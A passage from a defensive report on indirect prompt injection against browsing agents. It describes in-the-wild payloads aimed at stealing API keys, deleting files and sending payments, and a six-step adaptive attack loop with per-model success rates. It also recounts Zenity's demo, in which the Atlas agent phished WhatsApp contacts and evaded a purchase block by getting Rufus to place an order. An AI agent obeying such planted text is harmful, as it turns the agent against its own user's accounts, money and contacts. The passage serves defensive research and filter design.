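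The security company Forcepoint found similar material at about the same time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes examples meant to obtain an API key, delete files and send a fixed payment. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. But Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains, which suggested that the people who wrote them were using organised tools. One widely distributed instruction looked like a test, possibly to learn which AI systems would obey before sending them something more harmful. By August, Underhill (2026) was reporting in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to target agents.

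### Attacks revised after each failure

An attacker can test which systems obey an instruction and use the results to write a better one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues used a program called BrowseSafe-Adapt to measure how much this helps. Each case combines an agent, a page from *BrowseSafe++*, a user's task and an attacker's goal.

1. The program builds an isolated test environment with the pages, tools, files, messages and invented private data that the task needs. It also fixes what will count as success for the attacker.
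2. The agent carries out the user's task on a page that contains the original instruction.
3. A verifier checks the agent's answer and any changes in the test environment. If the attack has failed, the verifier lists the parts of the goal that are still missing.
4. A language model examines what the agent did and explains why the attack failed.
5. Another model rewrites the instruction. It may change the wording, the formatting and the position on the page, but not the user's task or the rest of the page.
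6. The program resets the environment and tries again, up to a total of 64 attempts.

The program also keeps a record of attempts grouped by strategy, and it periodically restarts from the original instruction and the best versions so far. This stops it from producing 64 slight variations on one idea.

The researchers ran 1,024 tasks against each of seven agents. The table shows the attack success rates.

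| Agent's model | Original instruction | After up to 64 attempts | State goals | Answer goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% | 40.57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% | 81.43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% | 86.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% | 96.86% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% | 98.00% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% | 96.86% |
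| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% | 97.00% |

The original instructions almost always failed, but rewriting them raised the success rate to between 30.66% and 95.41%. On 284 tasks, the program eventually succeeded against all seven agents. A low success rate with today's instructions is therefore poor evidence that an agent is safe. Kimi K2 obeyed fewer of the original instructions than Claude Sonnet 5 did, but was about three times as vulnerable to the rewritten ones.

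The last two columns separate two kinds of goal, both measured after revision. An answer goal aims to change what the agent tells the user, for example by getting the word "marmalade" into a summary of the kettle page. A state goal aims to change something in the agent's surroundings, such as a file or an account setting. The published rates imply about 700 tasks with answer goals and 290 with state goals, so the overall figures mostly reflect answer goals, which are easier to achieve.

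Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 resisted state goals much better than answer goals. This is reassuring for agents that can send messages or spend money, although 7.90% is still about 23 successful attacks. Answers are harder to protect by other means, because software can block an agent from changing a delivery address but can't block it from writing a summary the user asked for.

These percentages count a case as a success if any one of the 64 attempts works, so they don't measure the chance that an ordinary page will mislead an agent. The winning instruction might fail on the next visit. The program also used a record of the agent's run, which an outsider attacking a company's product might not see in full. But an attacker can often use the same product privately and test many versions before publishing one. The seven targets did not include GPT-6 Astra, which was the best of the general models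 at detecting instructions in the same study.

### Why revision favours visible text

A visible-text filter removes a hidden paragraph whatever it contains, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording it. But the attacker can move the instruction into visible text, which the filter keeps, and then revise the wording as often as necessary.

About 90% of the instructions in *BrowseSafe++* are in ordinary page content, such as paragraphs, user posts, shared documents and messages. Most of the adaptive attacks therefore started from text that a visible-text filter would probably have kept. The 90% figure isn't evidence that attackers prefer those places, because the researchers moved any instruction that didn't appear in every view of its page.

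Chen, Zhang and colleagues did not test such a filter, but they tested their own trained detector, which screened pages before they reached Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The detector read each page as Markdown and substituted a notice for any page it flagged.

| Measure | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the original instruction | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
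| Success within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| User tasks completed on clean pages | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with original instructions, so a test with only fixed attacks would have made it look excellent. It mainly delayed revised attacks. Of the 862 attacks that eventually succeeded, 848 were on pages the detector had passed as clean. Users might not have noticed either, because the agent also finished its proper task in 182 of the 194 successful attacks with state goals.

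The same weakness appeared in the OpenRAG-Soc experiment, where commands in visible text made up 49% of the attacks that succeeded despite the defences.

### A comment that reached WhatsApp and Amazon

Zenity's *Grand Theft Atlas* describes a demonstration attack that began with a visible comment. Zenity, which sells security for AI systems, planted the comment under a popular post on X. A user then asked Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread. The comment led the agent to a site that Zenity had built, and the agent then sent a phishing message to every contact in the user's WhatsApp account.

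A second attack began the same way. Atlas put goods in the user's Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. Fixed code stopped the agent from pressing the final purchase button, and Zenity never found a way past that limit. Instead, Atlas asked Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to place the order, and Rufus did.

Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* calls the instructions hidden, but Zenity's own account describes a public comment and a site made to look genuine. A visible-text filter could have removed invisible text, but a public comment survives conversion to plain text, visibility tests and a screenshot. The social network X would also pass a check on popularity or reputation.

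Domain rules could still have interrupted the attack at a later step. An allowlist without Zenity's new site would have stopped the agent from following the comment to that site. There would also have been no reason to include WhatsApp or Amazon in an allowlist made for the task, since the user had asked only for a newsletter.

Zenity gives no success rate, and its researchers revised the attack repeatedly before it worked. They reported it to OpenAI in January 2026. According to Gulf News, OpenAI has since strengthened its protections and planned to discontinue Atlas in August. The wider study found more than 20 security issues in AI browsers and extensions from five companies. SecurityWeek also reports a companion attack on Claude in Chrome.

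### Choosing a filter for present and expected attacks

Rendering clearly works better than stripping against current attacks. Stripping would leave up to 61% of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found outside the headers, while a full visible-text filter would leave 3% to 25%, depending on how many of the instructions whose visibility couldn't be checked were visible. The instructions left by stripping also reach the model in the form that it followed most often in their experiment.

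Whether that advantage justifies running a browser depends on what the agent can do. If an agent only summarises public pages, most of the instructions it encounters today would at worst spoil a summary, and stripping may be enough. The few malicious pages could do more harm if the agent can make payments or send messages, so the extra seconds of rendering are easier to justify.

Both filters are less useful against an attacker who expects them, but how much less depends on the site. On an honest shop's page, a filter that forces the attacker to use visible text still helps, because someone may report or delete the text. On a site that the attacker owns, nobody will complain, and there may be no human visitors. The attacker can write the instruction in large black letters, and only a rule about which sites the agent may open would keep it away from the model.

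Neither kind of filter helps much with text that outsiders post on trusted sites. Outsiders supplied about a fifth of the planted instructions in Common Crawl, mostly in hosted content such as job advertisements, and Zenity's attack began with a comment. A developer whose agent reads reviews, comments or messages should assume, when choosing defences, that the instruction will be visible and well written. A useful test would move known instructions into visible text and revise them by trying them on the finished agent, since testing the original hidden versions would mostly measure how well the filter handles methods that attackers can easily abandon.
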